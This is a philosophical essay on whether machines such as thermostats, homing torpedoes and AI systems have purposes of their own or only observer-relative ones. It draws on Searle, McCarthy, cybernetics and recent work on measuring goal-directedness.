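# Observer-relative and intrinsic purposes in designed machines

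## What it means for a purpose to belong to a machine

Nobody disputes that machines have purposes in some sense. A thermostat is there to keep a room warm, and a chess program plays to win. Philosophers dispute whether such purposes ever belong to the machines themselves. On one view, the purposes exist only because of the people who build, use or watch the machine, so that a thermostat has its purpose much as a banknote has its value. On the other view, some machines have purposes that would exist whatever anyone thought, because of how the machines regulate themselves, how they came to be as they are, or what they need to persist. Much of this argument has been about very simple objects, such as a screwdriver.

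In *The Construction of Social Reality*, John Searle (1995) uses a screwdriver to distinguish two kinds of features. It has a certain mass and chemical composition, and it is made partly of wood and partly of metal. Searle calls these features intrinsic because the object has them whatever anyone's attitude to it. It is also a screwdriver, but only because people use it as one, made it to be one, or regard it as one. He calls this kind of feature observer-relative, though the term is a little narrow, since his "observers" include makers, designers, owners, buyers and sellers. The screwdriver is still a single piece of wood and metal, with a further fact about it that depends on these people.

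Searle offers a test that he admits is rough. A feature is intrinsic if it could exist even if there had never been any human beings or other sentient beings. Mass passes, but being a screwdriver fails, because a lump of exactly that shape formed by accident on a lifeless planet would not be a screwdriver. Beliefs and desires also fail, since they require sentient beings, yet a carpenter's belief that an object is a screwdriver is a fact about the carpenter that doesn't depend on anyone else's opinion. Searle therefore counts mental states as intrinsic, along with any features that exist independently of all mental states. He says that God, looking at the world from outside, would see no screwdrivers, only people treating certain objects as screwdrivers.

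If a machine had a desire in the full sense in which a thirsty person has one, that desire would be intrinsic to the machine, regardless of who built it. So the distinction between observer-relative and intrinsic purposes does not by itself show that machines lack purposes of their own. Searle reaches that conclusion by adding two further claims, that functions are always observer-relative and that devices like thermostats have no mental states, and each needs its own defence.

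### Why observer-relative does not mean a matter of opinion

Someone who insists that Searle's screwdriver is a spoon is wrong, and anyone can check. To account for this, Searle distinguishes two senses of "objective". In the epistemic sense, the word applies to judgments. The judgment that Rembrandt lived in Amsterdam during 1632 is objective because the facts settle it whatever anyone feels, while the judgment that he was a better artist than Rubens is subjective. In the ontological sense, the word applies to how things exist. A mountain exists objectively because it exists whether or not anybody perceives it, while a pain exists subjectively because it exists only if somebody feels it.

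Something can be subjective in one sense and objective in the other. "I now have a pain in my lower back" reports an objective fact about something that exists subjectively, while "Mount Everest is more beautiful than Mount Whitney" makes a subjective judgment about two things that exist objectively. Being a screwdriver is like the pain. The feature depends on minds for its existence, but it is still a fact that the object has it.

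Searle illustrates the distinction with pairs of statements about the same thing. An object is intrinsically a stone, but it is a paperweight only relative to observers. It is intrinsic that the moon causes the tides, but observer-relative that it is beautiful tonight. It is also intrinsic that earthquakes often occur where tectonic plates meet, but observer-relative that they are bad for real estate values. Of the observer-relative statements, only the one about the moon's beauty is a matter of taste. An estate agent, for example, can be wrong about house prices, even though prices would not exist without people.

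There is a limit, however, to how wrong people can be about the functions they assign. Searle remarks that most drivers probably do not know that the function of a car's drive shaft is to transmit power to the axles, but somebody has to be capable of understanding what it is for, or nobody could have given it that function. In *Realism and Human Kinds*, Thomasson (2003) argues that because artifacts depend on our beliefs and intentions, we have a privileged knowledge of our own kinds of artifact, which protects us from certain sorts of ignorance and error that we could fall into about mass. This suggests a rough sign for harder cases. If everyone concerned, including the designers, could be mistaken about what a machine is pursuing, then their attitudes are probably not what makes it true that the machine pursues it.

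Some philosophers deny that depending on minds makes a thing any less real. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* argues that a telephone must have an intended function to be a telephone, but that telephones and their breakdowns are still real. This conflicts with Searle's picture of a God who sees no screwdrivers, but not with his distinction between intrinsic and observer-relative features, because both sides agree that a telephone depends on someone's intention.

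### Functions, goals and aboutness

"Purpose" is a loose word, and it covers at least three properties that a machine might have.

A function is what a thing or a part is for, as opposed to everything else it does. The function of a safety valve is to prevent explosions, and Searle points out that this is true even of a valve too badly made to prevent any.

A goal is a state that a whole system pursues or tends to restore. For example, a chess computer has the goal of defeating its opponent. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) give this example in *Intentionality* and label the goal "artificial, derived".

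Intentionality is the property of being about something. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives the examples of a stripe on a map, which is about a river, and the needle of a fuel gauge, which is about the amount of fuel in the tank. The name "Zeus" has intentionality too, since it purports to be about someone, even though Zeus doesn't exist. Beliefs and fears have intentionality just as much as intentions to act do.

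A thing can have one of these properties without the others. A screwdriver has a function, but it has no goal and is not about anything. A fuel gauge has a function and its needle is about something, yet it has no goal. Human beings have goals and beliefs but, Searle observes, no function as such, unless we think of them as parts of some larger system, as we do with police officers and professors. The chess computer seems to have all of these properties, but its function and its goal can differ. If a company sells it to give beginners practice, its function is to teach, while its goal on the board is checkmate. An argument about one property therefore does not carry over to the others. Even if Searle is right that every function is observer-relative, it does not follow that every goal is.

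In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle divides aboutness further, using three remarks about thirst. A man who has drunk nothing all day says that he is thirsty, that his lawn is thirsty, and that the French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty". The man's thirst is a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink, and its aboutness does not come from anything else. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality, though the more common name is original intentionality. The French sentence really does mean something, but its intentionality is derived, because its meaning comes from French speakers and the same marks could have meant something different or nothing at all. The lawn has no intentionality. Its owner talks as if it were thirsty because it is in a condition in which he would be thirsty. Searle calls this as-if intentionality and warns that it is not a kind of intentionality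 at all. He counts talk of a thermostat "perceiving" a change in temperature as another example.

Derived and as-if intentionality are easy to confuse, since neither a map nor a lawn has a mind. A map has derived intentionality because people gave it a meaning, so it can misrepresent California. A parched lawn has only as-if intentionality, and it cannot misrepresent anything because it represents nothing.

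Searle argues that without the distinction between original and as-if intentionality, everything would have a mind. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following a rule about distance and time. If behaving that way were enough for having desires, the stone would have them, and so would everything else that obeys a law of nature. The argument works against the view that lawful behaviour is sufficient, but it is much less effective against views that require more, for instance that the system correct its own errors, or that it exist because its ancestors did the same thing successfully. A stone meets neither condition, and some machines arguably meet one or the other.

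Dennett and Haugeland imagine an encyclopedia loaded into a computer, with its index turned into a question-answering system. Naive users might think they were communicating with another person, but most of us would say that the system is a tool and that its aboutness is a by-product of our using it. Dennett and Haugeland find this line of thought persuasive but add that "it is not really an argument". The approach they consider most promising denies that human mental states have original intentionality. If they are right, people and machines differ less than the contrast suggests, because people also lack original intentionality.

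Most philosophers who accept original intentionality think it must have some explanation in other terms. The candidates Speaks lists include theories on which an internal state is about whatever causes it under suitable conditions, and one on which it is about whatever it has the biological function of accompanying. Searle himself protests that "intrinsic" never meant mysterious or beyond scientific study. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on language models that adopts his vocabulary, likewise allows that intrinsic intentionality may be physically realised. One can therefore ask whether some machine also satisfies whatever physical conditions turn out to explain the aboutness of a thought.

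### Depending on a maker

The claim that a machine depends on its designers for its existence is different from the claim that its purpose consists in somebody's attitude, so that without the attitude there would be no purpose. The first claim is about the machine's past, and it is true of every artifact, since artifacts are by definition objects "intentionally made to serve a given purpose", a phrase that *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) adopts. People often argue that any purpose a machine has must be its designers' because they designed it, but this confuses the two claims.

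Whether people made a thing and whether its features depend on how they use or regard it are separate questions. Nobody made the stone on the desk, but it is a paperweight only because of what people do with it. Conversely, people can produce an animal whose purposes are its own. Searle is completely convinced that dogs have conscious states such as hunger and thirst. Suppose that breeders produced a line of dogs for herding sheep. The dogs would not exist or be eager to herd without the breeders, but the eagerness is the dogs' own and would remain if every shepherd died. *Natural Kinds Mind Independence and Defeasibility* (2019) lists genetically modified organisms, artificially selected organisms and synthetic chemicals as things that people cause to exist and whose features people then have to study. For example, a chemist who makes a new compound cannot choose its boiling point.

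Because makers influence AI systems so extensively, it is easy to confuse ends that makers impose with ends that are observer-relative. According to *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), an oak's growth and reproduction are ends that arise from within it, whereas makers impose the ends of artifacts and users sustain them. The paper concludes that the ends of AI systems, such as maximising a reward or serving users, are extrinsic in the same way as a bed's function. It is hard to deny that makers impose these ends through training and deployment. If the ends also needed users to sustain them, they would be observer-relative, but this needs to be shown separately for a system that goes on acting when nobody is attending to it. The comparison with a bed does not show it, because a bed does nothing towards its end.

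Some philosophers hold that a living thing has interests because natural selection shaped its parts to do certain jobs. On this view, an organism that engineers built from scratch would have no interests, even if it were molecularly identical to an evolved one. *Biological Interests, Normative Functions, and Synthetic Biology* (2012) addresses this problem and defends a non-arbitrary account of interests, on which organisms have interests in a sense in which artifacts do not. If a manufactured bacterium can have interests, then having a designer does not rule them out, and some other difference must explain why a screwdriver has none.

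Even for ordinary artifacts, theorists disagree about how far people's attitudes determine function. Some appeal to the designer's intentions and others to users' practices. Still others appeal to the part an artifact plays in a larger system, such as a spam filter's role in handling email, or to the history that explains why it is there.

### What to ask of a machine

Three questions help to decide whether a machine's purpose is its own.

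An adjusted version of Searle's test is whether a machine's purpose would remain without makers, users and observers. Taken literally, the test would settle the question at once, because a world that never contained sentient beings would contain no thermostats. A thermostat that came together by chance would have no history, and on some theories function depends on history. It is fairer to leave the machine running, with its past unchanged, and remove only what people think it is for. If what the machine does and how it came to do it are enough to give it a purpose, the purpose is intrinsic.

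A purpose brings with it a standard of success and failure, and that standard needs a source. A stone cannot malfunction until someone uses it for something, such as a paperweight. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, shows that the source is hard to identify even for Searle's own example. Searle denies that a coin is a screwdriver just because it can turn a screw, so the physical capacity to do the job is not enough. Kroes asks why designers' intentions should count for more here than users' intentions, and finds no answer in Searle. He also describes a screwdriver that wears down until it is a bad screwdriver and finally not a screwdriver at all. He argues that it is doubtful anyone could say where on that line an object lies without already judging how well it ought to work. If he is right, the standard cannot be derived from a physical description of the object. For a machine that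 steers itself towards some state, there is at least one other candidate source, the state towards which it corrects itself. Whether that state amounts to a norm or only to a fact about the machine's behaviour is one of the main points of contention.

A purpose might belong to a machine in the sense that achieving it is good for the machine itself. The machine need not care about the purpose, since things can be good for something that has no mind. Searle's lawn is not literally thirsty, but water is still good for it. Oil is good for a car engine too, though it is natural to say that this is because the owner wants the engine to run. A robot vacuum cleaner left switched on in an abandoned house would keep returning to its dock whenever its battery ran low, even though nobody there wanted a clean floor, but it is much less clear that the charge would be good for the vacuum cleaner.

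## The thermostat: is the set temperature its goal or ours?

A simple wall thermostat is a switch that responds to temperature. Many older models contain a strip made of two metals, which bends as it warms because one metal expands more than the other. When the strip cools far enough, it closes a contact and starts the heater. We can describe this mechanism without mentioning beliefs or goals, but the computer scientist John McCarthy thought one could properly ascribe both to a thermostat. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) considers one that turns the heat off one degree above the set temperature, turns it on one degree below, and in between leaves the heat as it is. He ascribes to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK.

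McCarthy deliberately ascribes little to the thermostat. On his account, it has no opinion about who won the battle of Waterloo, or even about whether the heat is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. He also does not credit it with the concept of being too cold, because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language, not the device.

McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to understand them, and that he was partly out to provoke. But he had a general rule in mind. Ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone predict or repair the machine. When the upstairs rooms in his own house became too hot, one possibility was that the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" it was cold up there, and another was that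 the furnace thermostat wrongly "believed" the water was too cold. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve was stuck. Talk of beliefs gave the household a short list of possible faults without any study of the wiring. It also captures something thermostats have in common, since the ways they measure temperature differ much more than the beliefs McCarthy ascribes to them.

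### Searle's answer

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, quotes McCarthy's remark that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and takes it seriously. He explains that we find it natural to say an automatic door "knows" when to open because our tools extend our purposes. He thinks this is a metaphor, and that the door does not understand instructions from its photoelectric cell in the sense that he understands English.

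The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon meant their claims about computers literally, writing that the cognition they claimed for computers was exactly the same as in human beings. Searle therefore asks what would follow if the thermostat's beliefs were literal too. He argues that a science of the mind has to distinguish things that have minds from things that don't, and that the difference has to be intrinsic to the things. If it depended on the observer, anyone could treat hurricanes as mental and people as not. But if the "hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs, then so do the telephone, the adding machine and the light switch. Minds would then be everywhere, and the theory could no longer explain what distinguishes a mind from a thermostat or a liver.

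This argument shows that attributing literal beliefs to thermostats would be awkward for a science of the mind. It does not show that thermostats have no beliefs, which Searle acknowledges he asserts "without argument". In his view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He does say that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and that they have a definite content that the world can satisfy or fail to satisfy. Nervousness seems an unfair requirement, since plenty of human beliefs are neither nervous nor secure. Definite content is a better one, and McCarthy's own paper helps Searle here. McCarthy notes that one could instead give the thermostat a belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he says it is not clear which ascription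 is better. Nothing in the device seems to determine the answer.

McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that Searle had misunderstood him. He did not think that all machinery has beliefs. He thought one should ascribe them only to a system about which "someone's knowledge can best be expressed" by ascribing beliefs that satisfy suitable axioms. He had pointed out in 1979 that cars are more complicated than thermostats, yet it is hard to ascribe beliefs to them, and his preference for economical ascriptions gives none to stones. This is a good answer to the charge that mind would be everywhere, but it does not meet Searle's demand for an intrinsic difference, because what best expresses someone's knowledge depends on who that person is. An engineer with a circuit diagram has less reason to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat than a child does. This would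 not have troubled McCarthy, who held that ascribing mental qualities is perhaps never logically required "even for humans", so he and Searle disagreed about people as well as thermostats.

McCarthy's reply includes an example of how much as-if talk can explain. A child who is told that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot can predict that the furnace will go off. The child also learns that the device responds to the air around it rather than to the whole room. But this talk identifies no cause beyond the bending of the strip, and anyone who knows the switching temperatures can make the same prediction without it. It also doesn't explain why there is a thermostat on the wall, because that explanation has to mention the people who wanted a warm room.

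Searle's argument is about beliefs. Even if he is right that a thermostat has none, it might still have a goal.

### What the device does when nobody is there

Suppose that a thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls to 19.5°C and off when it reaches 20.5°C. It is 5°C outside. The room loses 0.2 degrees an hour for each degree of difference between inside and outside, and the heater adds 6 degrees an hour. The temperature T therefore changes, in degrees per hour, by

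6 − 0.2 × (T − 5) with the heater on, and −0.2 × (T − 5) with it off.

Near 20°C the room is 15 degrees warmer than outside, so it loses 3 degrees an hour. With the heater on, it gains 6 degrees an hour and loses 3, so it takes about 20 minutes to warm from 19.5 to 20.5. With the heater off, it cools back to 19.5 in about 20 minutes.

Opening a window raises the heat loss to 0.3 degrees an hour for each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, so the room loses 4.5 degrees an hour near 20°C. The heater now warms the room by only 1.5 degrees an hour, so it runs for about 40 minutes at a time, after which the room cools again in about 13. The heater runs three quarters of the time instead of half, and the room stays within the same limits.

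The starting temperature makes no lasting difference. With the window shut, a room that starts at 10°C and one that starts at 30°C are both within the limits in under two and a half hours. But the system cannot overcome some disturbances. If the window is open and the outside temperature drops to −5°C, the heater runs continuously and the room settles at 15°C.

None of this depends on an observer. If the occupants moved away and left the power on, and a storm blew the window open, the heater would start running for 40 minutes at a time, just as it would if they were home.

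### Reversing the contacts

If an installer reverses the contacts, the heater goes on above 20.5°C and off below 19.5°C. If the heater is on when the room is at 20°C, it stays on and the room warms towards 35°C, where it loses 6 degrees an hour, as much as the heater adds. If the heater is off at 20°C, the room cools to 5°C and stays there. Anyone living in the house would call the thermostat broken.

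It is hard to say why a thermostat is broken if it turns a heater on at 20.5°C and off at 19.5°C. The switch works, and it would be a good thermostat for an air conditioner, which should start and stop at those temperatures. So the fault can't lie in the switch alone and must involve its connection to the heater. But the switch and heater together also do exactly what their wiring makes them do. If someone had wired them this way on purpose, to find out how hot the room could get, nothing would be broken.

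Comparing a thermostat's present behavior with its past is not enough to tell whether it is faulty. A thermostat that used to bring the room back to 20°C will stop doing so if someone turns the dial down to 16°C, and nobody would call that a breakdown. A thermostat that left the factory with its contacts reversed would be faulty even though it had never worked.

That leaves people as the source of the thermostat's purpose: the manufacturer who designed it to control heaters, the installer who meant to fit it correctly, and the occupants who want to be warm. McCarthy reaches a similar view by asking whether a thermostat still knows that the room is too cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace. He would like to say that it does, because this helps with the repair, and he argues that we are entitled to distinguish "in our language" between a broken temperature control system and a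 collection of parts. McCarthy and Searle therefore disagree less about the thermostat's function than their quarrel suggests.

### A goal or only a stable state

A different approach lets people decide what counts as broken and looks for the goal in the system's behaviour. According to the biologist Daniel McShea, goal-directed systems are persistent, meaning that they return to their course after a disturbance, and plastic, meaning that they find that course from many starting points. Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, lists these marks and some others, including negative feedback, in which the gap between a present state and a reference state drives action that reduces the gap. (A definition of purpose from 1943 had relied on feedback alone.) He argues that defining a goal as a "far-from-equilibrium attractor" explains all these marks. An attractor is a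 state, or a cycle of states, towards which a system moves from a range of starting points. A system is far from equilibrium when it needs a continuing supply of energy to stay as it is. Heylighen stresses that none of this presupposes a designer, a conscious intention or a cause that works backwards in time.

The thermostat, heater and room fit this definition well. But so do things that seem to have no goal.

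Heylighen's condition rightly excludes an unheated room, which cools to 5°C from any starting temperature but is then in equilibrium with the air outside. A room whose thermostat has reversed contacts is a harder case. At 35°C its heater burns fuel all the time, and if a draught cools the room to 30°C, it warms up again. On the definition, 35°C looks like a goal, although it is only the highest temperature the heater can maintain. If a window is opened, however, the reversed system settles at 25°C, while a working thermostat keeps the room near 20°C by running the heater for longer. One might therefore also require that a system hold its state even when conditions change.

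A pan of boiling water meets this requirement too. It stays at about 100°C over a low flame or a high one, because extra heat only produces more steam, and it reaches that temperature whether the water started cold or lukewarm. Few people would say that the water has the goal of being at 100°C. Unlike the pan, the thermostat has a separate part that registers the temperature and controls the supply of heat, and a dial that changes the temperature held without changing the rest of the system. This physical difference would exist even if nobody had noticed it. With this addition, the account gives a clear sense in which holding the room at 20°C is something the thermostat does, whatever anyone thinks.

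If a thermostat's goal is the temperature it tends to hold, everyone can be wrong about that goal. Suppose the factory prints the scale in the wrong place, so that a dial set to 20 holds the room at 23°C. The makers and owners all believe the thermostat is keeping the room at 20°C, and they are wrong, which suggests that the temperature held does not depend on their attitudes. Yet the thermostat is also three degrees out, and its pattern of behaviour gives no basis for this criticism, since it holds 23°C very well. The pattern does allow for the thermostat failing to reach a temperature, as when the heater runs constantly on a freezing day and the room gets no warmer than 15°C, but not for its aiming at the wrong one. The room's tendency to return to a certain temperature is a fact about the thermostat and its surroundings, but we are the ones who require that temperature to be 20°C, and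 to that extent the goal is ours.

Some philosophers think that certain systems supply such a requirement for themselves. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also treat goals as attractors, though temporary ones, and base the norms of behaviour on how an organism maintains itself. A mammal whose temperature control went into reverse would die, so the reversal is bad for the mammal whether or not anyone is watching. A thermostat does nothing to keep itself in existence and is no worse off in a room at 5°C than in one at 20°C, so if norms come only from self-maintenance, it has none of its own.

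### Relative to a frame, or relative to minds

Some recent work on AI casts doubt even on the claim that a system's goal can be found in its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a measure on which a system is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal. Their main example is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. If there is no cheese in the maze, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so the measure cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. Similarly, on a summer day when it is 25°C outside, a working thermostat and one with cut wires both leave the heater off.

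Rajcic and Søgaard also ask how finely one should describe the goal. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Similarly, the thermostat's goal could be a room at 20°C, air at 20°C around the sensor, or a metal strip with a certain bend. These usually occur together, but a candle can warm the air around the sensor without warming the room, and a finger pressed against the strip can change its bend without changing the air temperature. Each experiment favours the narrower description. The more closely one bases the goal on the mechanism, the less it resembles the warm room that people had in mind.

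Looking inside a system is another way to search for goals. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, fine-tuned a language model with training signals that were either sparse, coming from a single word or word fragment in each text, or dense, coming from all of them. They then trained a classifier to tell the resulting models apart by their internal activity, and it succeeded on models fine-tuned on other data. They consider policies suited to sparse rewards more goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such methods can find particular goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a second classifier, given only the weights, did no better than chance at identifying each network's task. They concede that the fault may lie in the classifier. The result matters little for the thermostat, whose setting anyone can find by examining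 the dial and the switch. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows how well a model fits a system, not an objective property of the system.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a related conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, using the thermostat as their running example. They take an agent to be a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. One could draw the thermostat's boundary around the wall unit alone or include the heater. One could count every change of output as adaptation, or say that a device that always responds to the same input in the same way is not adapting. They also observe that even a broken thermostat that always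 sets the room to 20°C can be understood as having the goal of doing so.

That last example is weaker than it looks if one can interfere with the system. With the window shut, a heater stuck at half power and adding 3 degrees an hour would hold the room in the earlier example at exactly 20°C, and watching the room would never show that the heater isn't aiming at that temperature. If someone opens the window, the room falls to 15°C. Abel and colleagues themselves mention that behaviour underdetermines goals when nobody intervenes. Intervention does not remove every choice, but it distinguishes the stuck heater from the working thermostat however one draws the boundary.

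A feature can be relative to a frame without being relative to minds in Searle's sense. The moon has one speed relative to the earth and another relative to the sun, and it would have both if there had never been any sentient beings. So its speed passes Searle's test for an intrinsic feature, even though one has to name a frame to state it. Being a paperweight does depend on minds, since no choice of boundary or physical variables will make a stone into one. If a thermostat has a goal only relative to a boundary and a set of variables, its goal may pass Searle's test as the moon's speed does.

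The comparison with physics is imperfect, because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues say they have not yet rigorously defined a frame. They also call the choice of what counts as a meaningful goal arbitrary, and a common way of making that choice depends on an observer's mind. On Dennett's "intentional stance", we treat a system as having beliefs and goals when doing so helps us predict it. Xu and Rivera take this to imply that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. How much it helps depends on what the predictor already knows, as with McCarthy's engineer and child. If we instead require a sensor, a controlled supply of heat and an adjustable setting, we are still choosing the criterion, but whether a given device meets it does not depend on us.

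## The target-seeking torpedo and the dispute of 1943 to 1953

A thermostat holds a room at the temperature set on its dial, whereas a homing torpedo pursues a target. It carries underwater microphones, and its rudder turns it toward the side where a ship's propellers are louder, so it follows the ship if the ship swerves. Navies first used such weapons during the Second World War. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) chose a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as their example of a machine that is "intrinsically purposeful".

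The paper by the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Over the next ten years it drew some of the most searching objections to the idea that a machine could have a purpose of its own.

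### What makes a machine "intrinsically purposeful"

Rosenblueth and colleagues set out to classify behaviour without looking inside the thing behaving. They defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Their "behaviouristic" method used only a thing's inputs (outside events that modify it) and its outputs (changes it produces in its surroundings). They contrasted this with the "functional" study of a thing's internal structure. Their word "functional" does not refer to what a thing is for.

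Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive because its energy came from the throw, and a soaring bird is passive because its energy comes from moving air. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. The torpedo's goal, for example, is to be in the same place as the ship at the same time. Active behaviour without a goal is purposeless, or random.

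Purposeful behaviour can occur with or without feedback. When a frog strikes at a fly, the strike is over before any signal from the fly could alter it. The torpedo receives signals from the ship throughout its run and keeps adjusting its course to them. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour that negative feedback controls in this way. Some of this behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues suspected that a capacity for high orders of prediction partly distinguishes humans from other mammals.

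In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow rejected the view that all machines are purposeful, and gave three counterexamples. People design a roulette wheel so that its behaviour has no goal. They design a clock for a purpose, but its movement is not directed towards any final condition. A gun may serve a definite purpose, but reaching a goal is not part of how it performs, since someone can also fire it at random.

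The comparison with the gun best shows what they meant by "intrinsically". A marksman who sees a shot go wide corrects the next one, but the torpedo's corrections take place inside the machine. The torpedo would keep turning after its target even if the submarine that fired it sank a moment later with everyone aboard. To this extent their use of the word agrees with Searle's, because the steering does not depend on anyone's attitude.

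The torpedo can steer towards something that nobody wants it to hit. Suppose the enemy ship stops its engines, so that the loudest propellers in the area are those of the submarine that fired the torpedo. The torpedo turns round and sinks the submarine. It has failed in its function, which was to sink the enemy, but it has reached the thing it was steering towards. Since no maker or user wanted the submarine sunk, their wishes cannot be what made the submarine its target.

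Rosenblueth and colleagues defined behaviour as purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and they admitted that this was vague. They defended the concept by appealing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the goal, and the movements follow without the person commanding particular muscles to contract in a particular order. They concluded that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. This is a good reason to think that people have purposes, but it does not support the claim that the torpedo has one, because nobody thinks a torpedo acts voluntarily. That claim has to rest on the similarity between the torpedo's behaviour and ours.

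The paper was more successful in answering an old objection to the idea of purpose. Scientists had distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to require a future event to cause a present one. But a torpedo's rudder turns because of the sound arriving now, not the later collision, and the turn changes the sound that arrives next. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore saw no conflict between teleology and determinism.

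### A steering fault and a tremor

Negative feedback can go wrong in a characteristic way. Suppose that a torpedo is pointing 10 degrees to the left of its target, and that it responds to each reading by turning through some multiple k of the error before it takes another reading. If the error is e, the new error is

(1 − k) × e.

With k at one half, the error shrinks from 10 degrees to 5 and then to 2.5. With k at one and a half, the torpedo overshoots and points 5 degrees to the right, then 2.5 degrees to the left, but the error still shrinks. With k at two and a half, it swings to 15 degrees on the right, then 22.5 on the left, then almost 34 on the right, and misses. The error shrinks only if k is between 0 and 2.

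Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any patients behaved like this when they tried to pick something up. Rosenblueth answered at once that some did, and that the condition, called purpose tremor, often followed injury to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. A patient with purpose tremor looks normal at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, he makes wider and wider swings as the glass gets nearer, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

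The comparison is good evidence that feedback plays a part in how people carry out their purposes, but weaker evidence that having a purpose consists in feedback. The patient wants to drink as much as anyone else does, even though his control has failed. Somebody completely paralysed can also want to drink, with no behaviour for feedback to regulate. The torpedo clearly has control, and the argument of the next decade was about whether that is enough for it to have a goal.

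### Taylor's objections

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, published the first detailed criticism of the paper. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that its definition of behaviour covers even a still object if the things around it are moving. A milestone changes its position relative to every passing car, so by this definition it behaves. The objection does little to undermine the paper, because the definition was meant to be very broad and the later categories narrow it down. A milestone supplies no energy, so its behaviour is passive and cannot be purposeful.

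Taylor's second complaint has more serious consequences. Rosenblueth and colleagues had defined a goal by means of a "correlation" that they never explained, and Taylor took this to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, things that nobody would call purposeful meet the definition. As Nahas (2025) recounts in *Organisms as Agents*, Taylor observed that one could make a roulette wheel purposeful by adding a weight to it, and that a clock would become purposeful if it broke down at midnight on the first of January. The weighted wheel comes to rest in a definite relation to one of its numbers, and the clock stops in a definite relation to the start of the year.

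Of these examples, only the clock is a difficulty for the 1943 paper. The wheel's behaviour is passive, because the croupier's hand supplies its energy. The clock runs on its own spring, but nothing about midnight guides it towards breaking down, so a requirement of feedback would exclude it. Rosenblueth and colleagues did remark that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but they also counted the frog's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas suggests that they used "feedback" in two ways, so that the frog needs a signal from the fly to start its strike, whereas "teleological" behaviour needs signals that continue to modify it.

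Taylor's third objection was that one cannot single out the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The torpedo's run has many results, including contact with a hull, an explosion, a hole in the ship, an empty fuel tank and scattered metal on the seabed. We pick out the damage to the ship because that is why navies build torpedoes. Taylor noted that even the ship is the wrong choice if the goal is meant to be what the users have in mind, since they want the torpedo to destroy the ship and not merely reach it.

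Feedback considerably narrows the range of results that could count as the torpedo's purpose. The rudder responds to the direction of the sound, so if the ship had been somewhere else, the torpedo would have gone there instead. The rudder does not respond to the position of the wreckage on the seabed or to whether the ship has a hole in it. An experimenter can therefore discover what the torpedo steers by without knowing why the navy bought it. But the purpose found this way is only to approach a source of noise, not to destroy an enemy ship. Taylor was right that human purposes supply the difference between the two, but wrong if he thought that without them every result would be an equally good candidate.

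### The driver and the driverless car

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same journal in 1950, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the paper. They gave up the rule that only active behaviour can be purposeful, and counted the compass needle and the weighted roulette wheel as examples of passive purposeful behaviour. In doing so, they accepted one of the cases Taylor had used against them.

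Rosenblueth and Wiener reasoned that if the concept of purpose is to be useful to science, one must be able to recognise purpose from an act, without speculating about the structure or nature of the thing that acts. Their example, which *The Engineering of Purpose* uses as an epigraph, was a car following a man along a road, clearly in order to run him down. The car may have a human driver, or it may have mechanical sense organs and controls. They asked what important difference this would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour.

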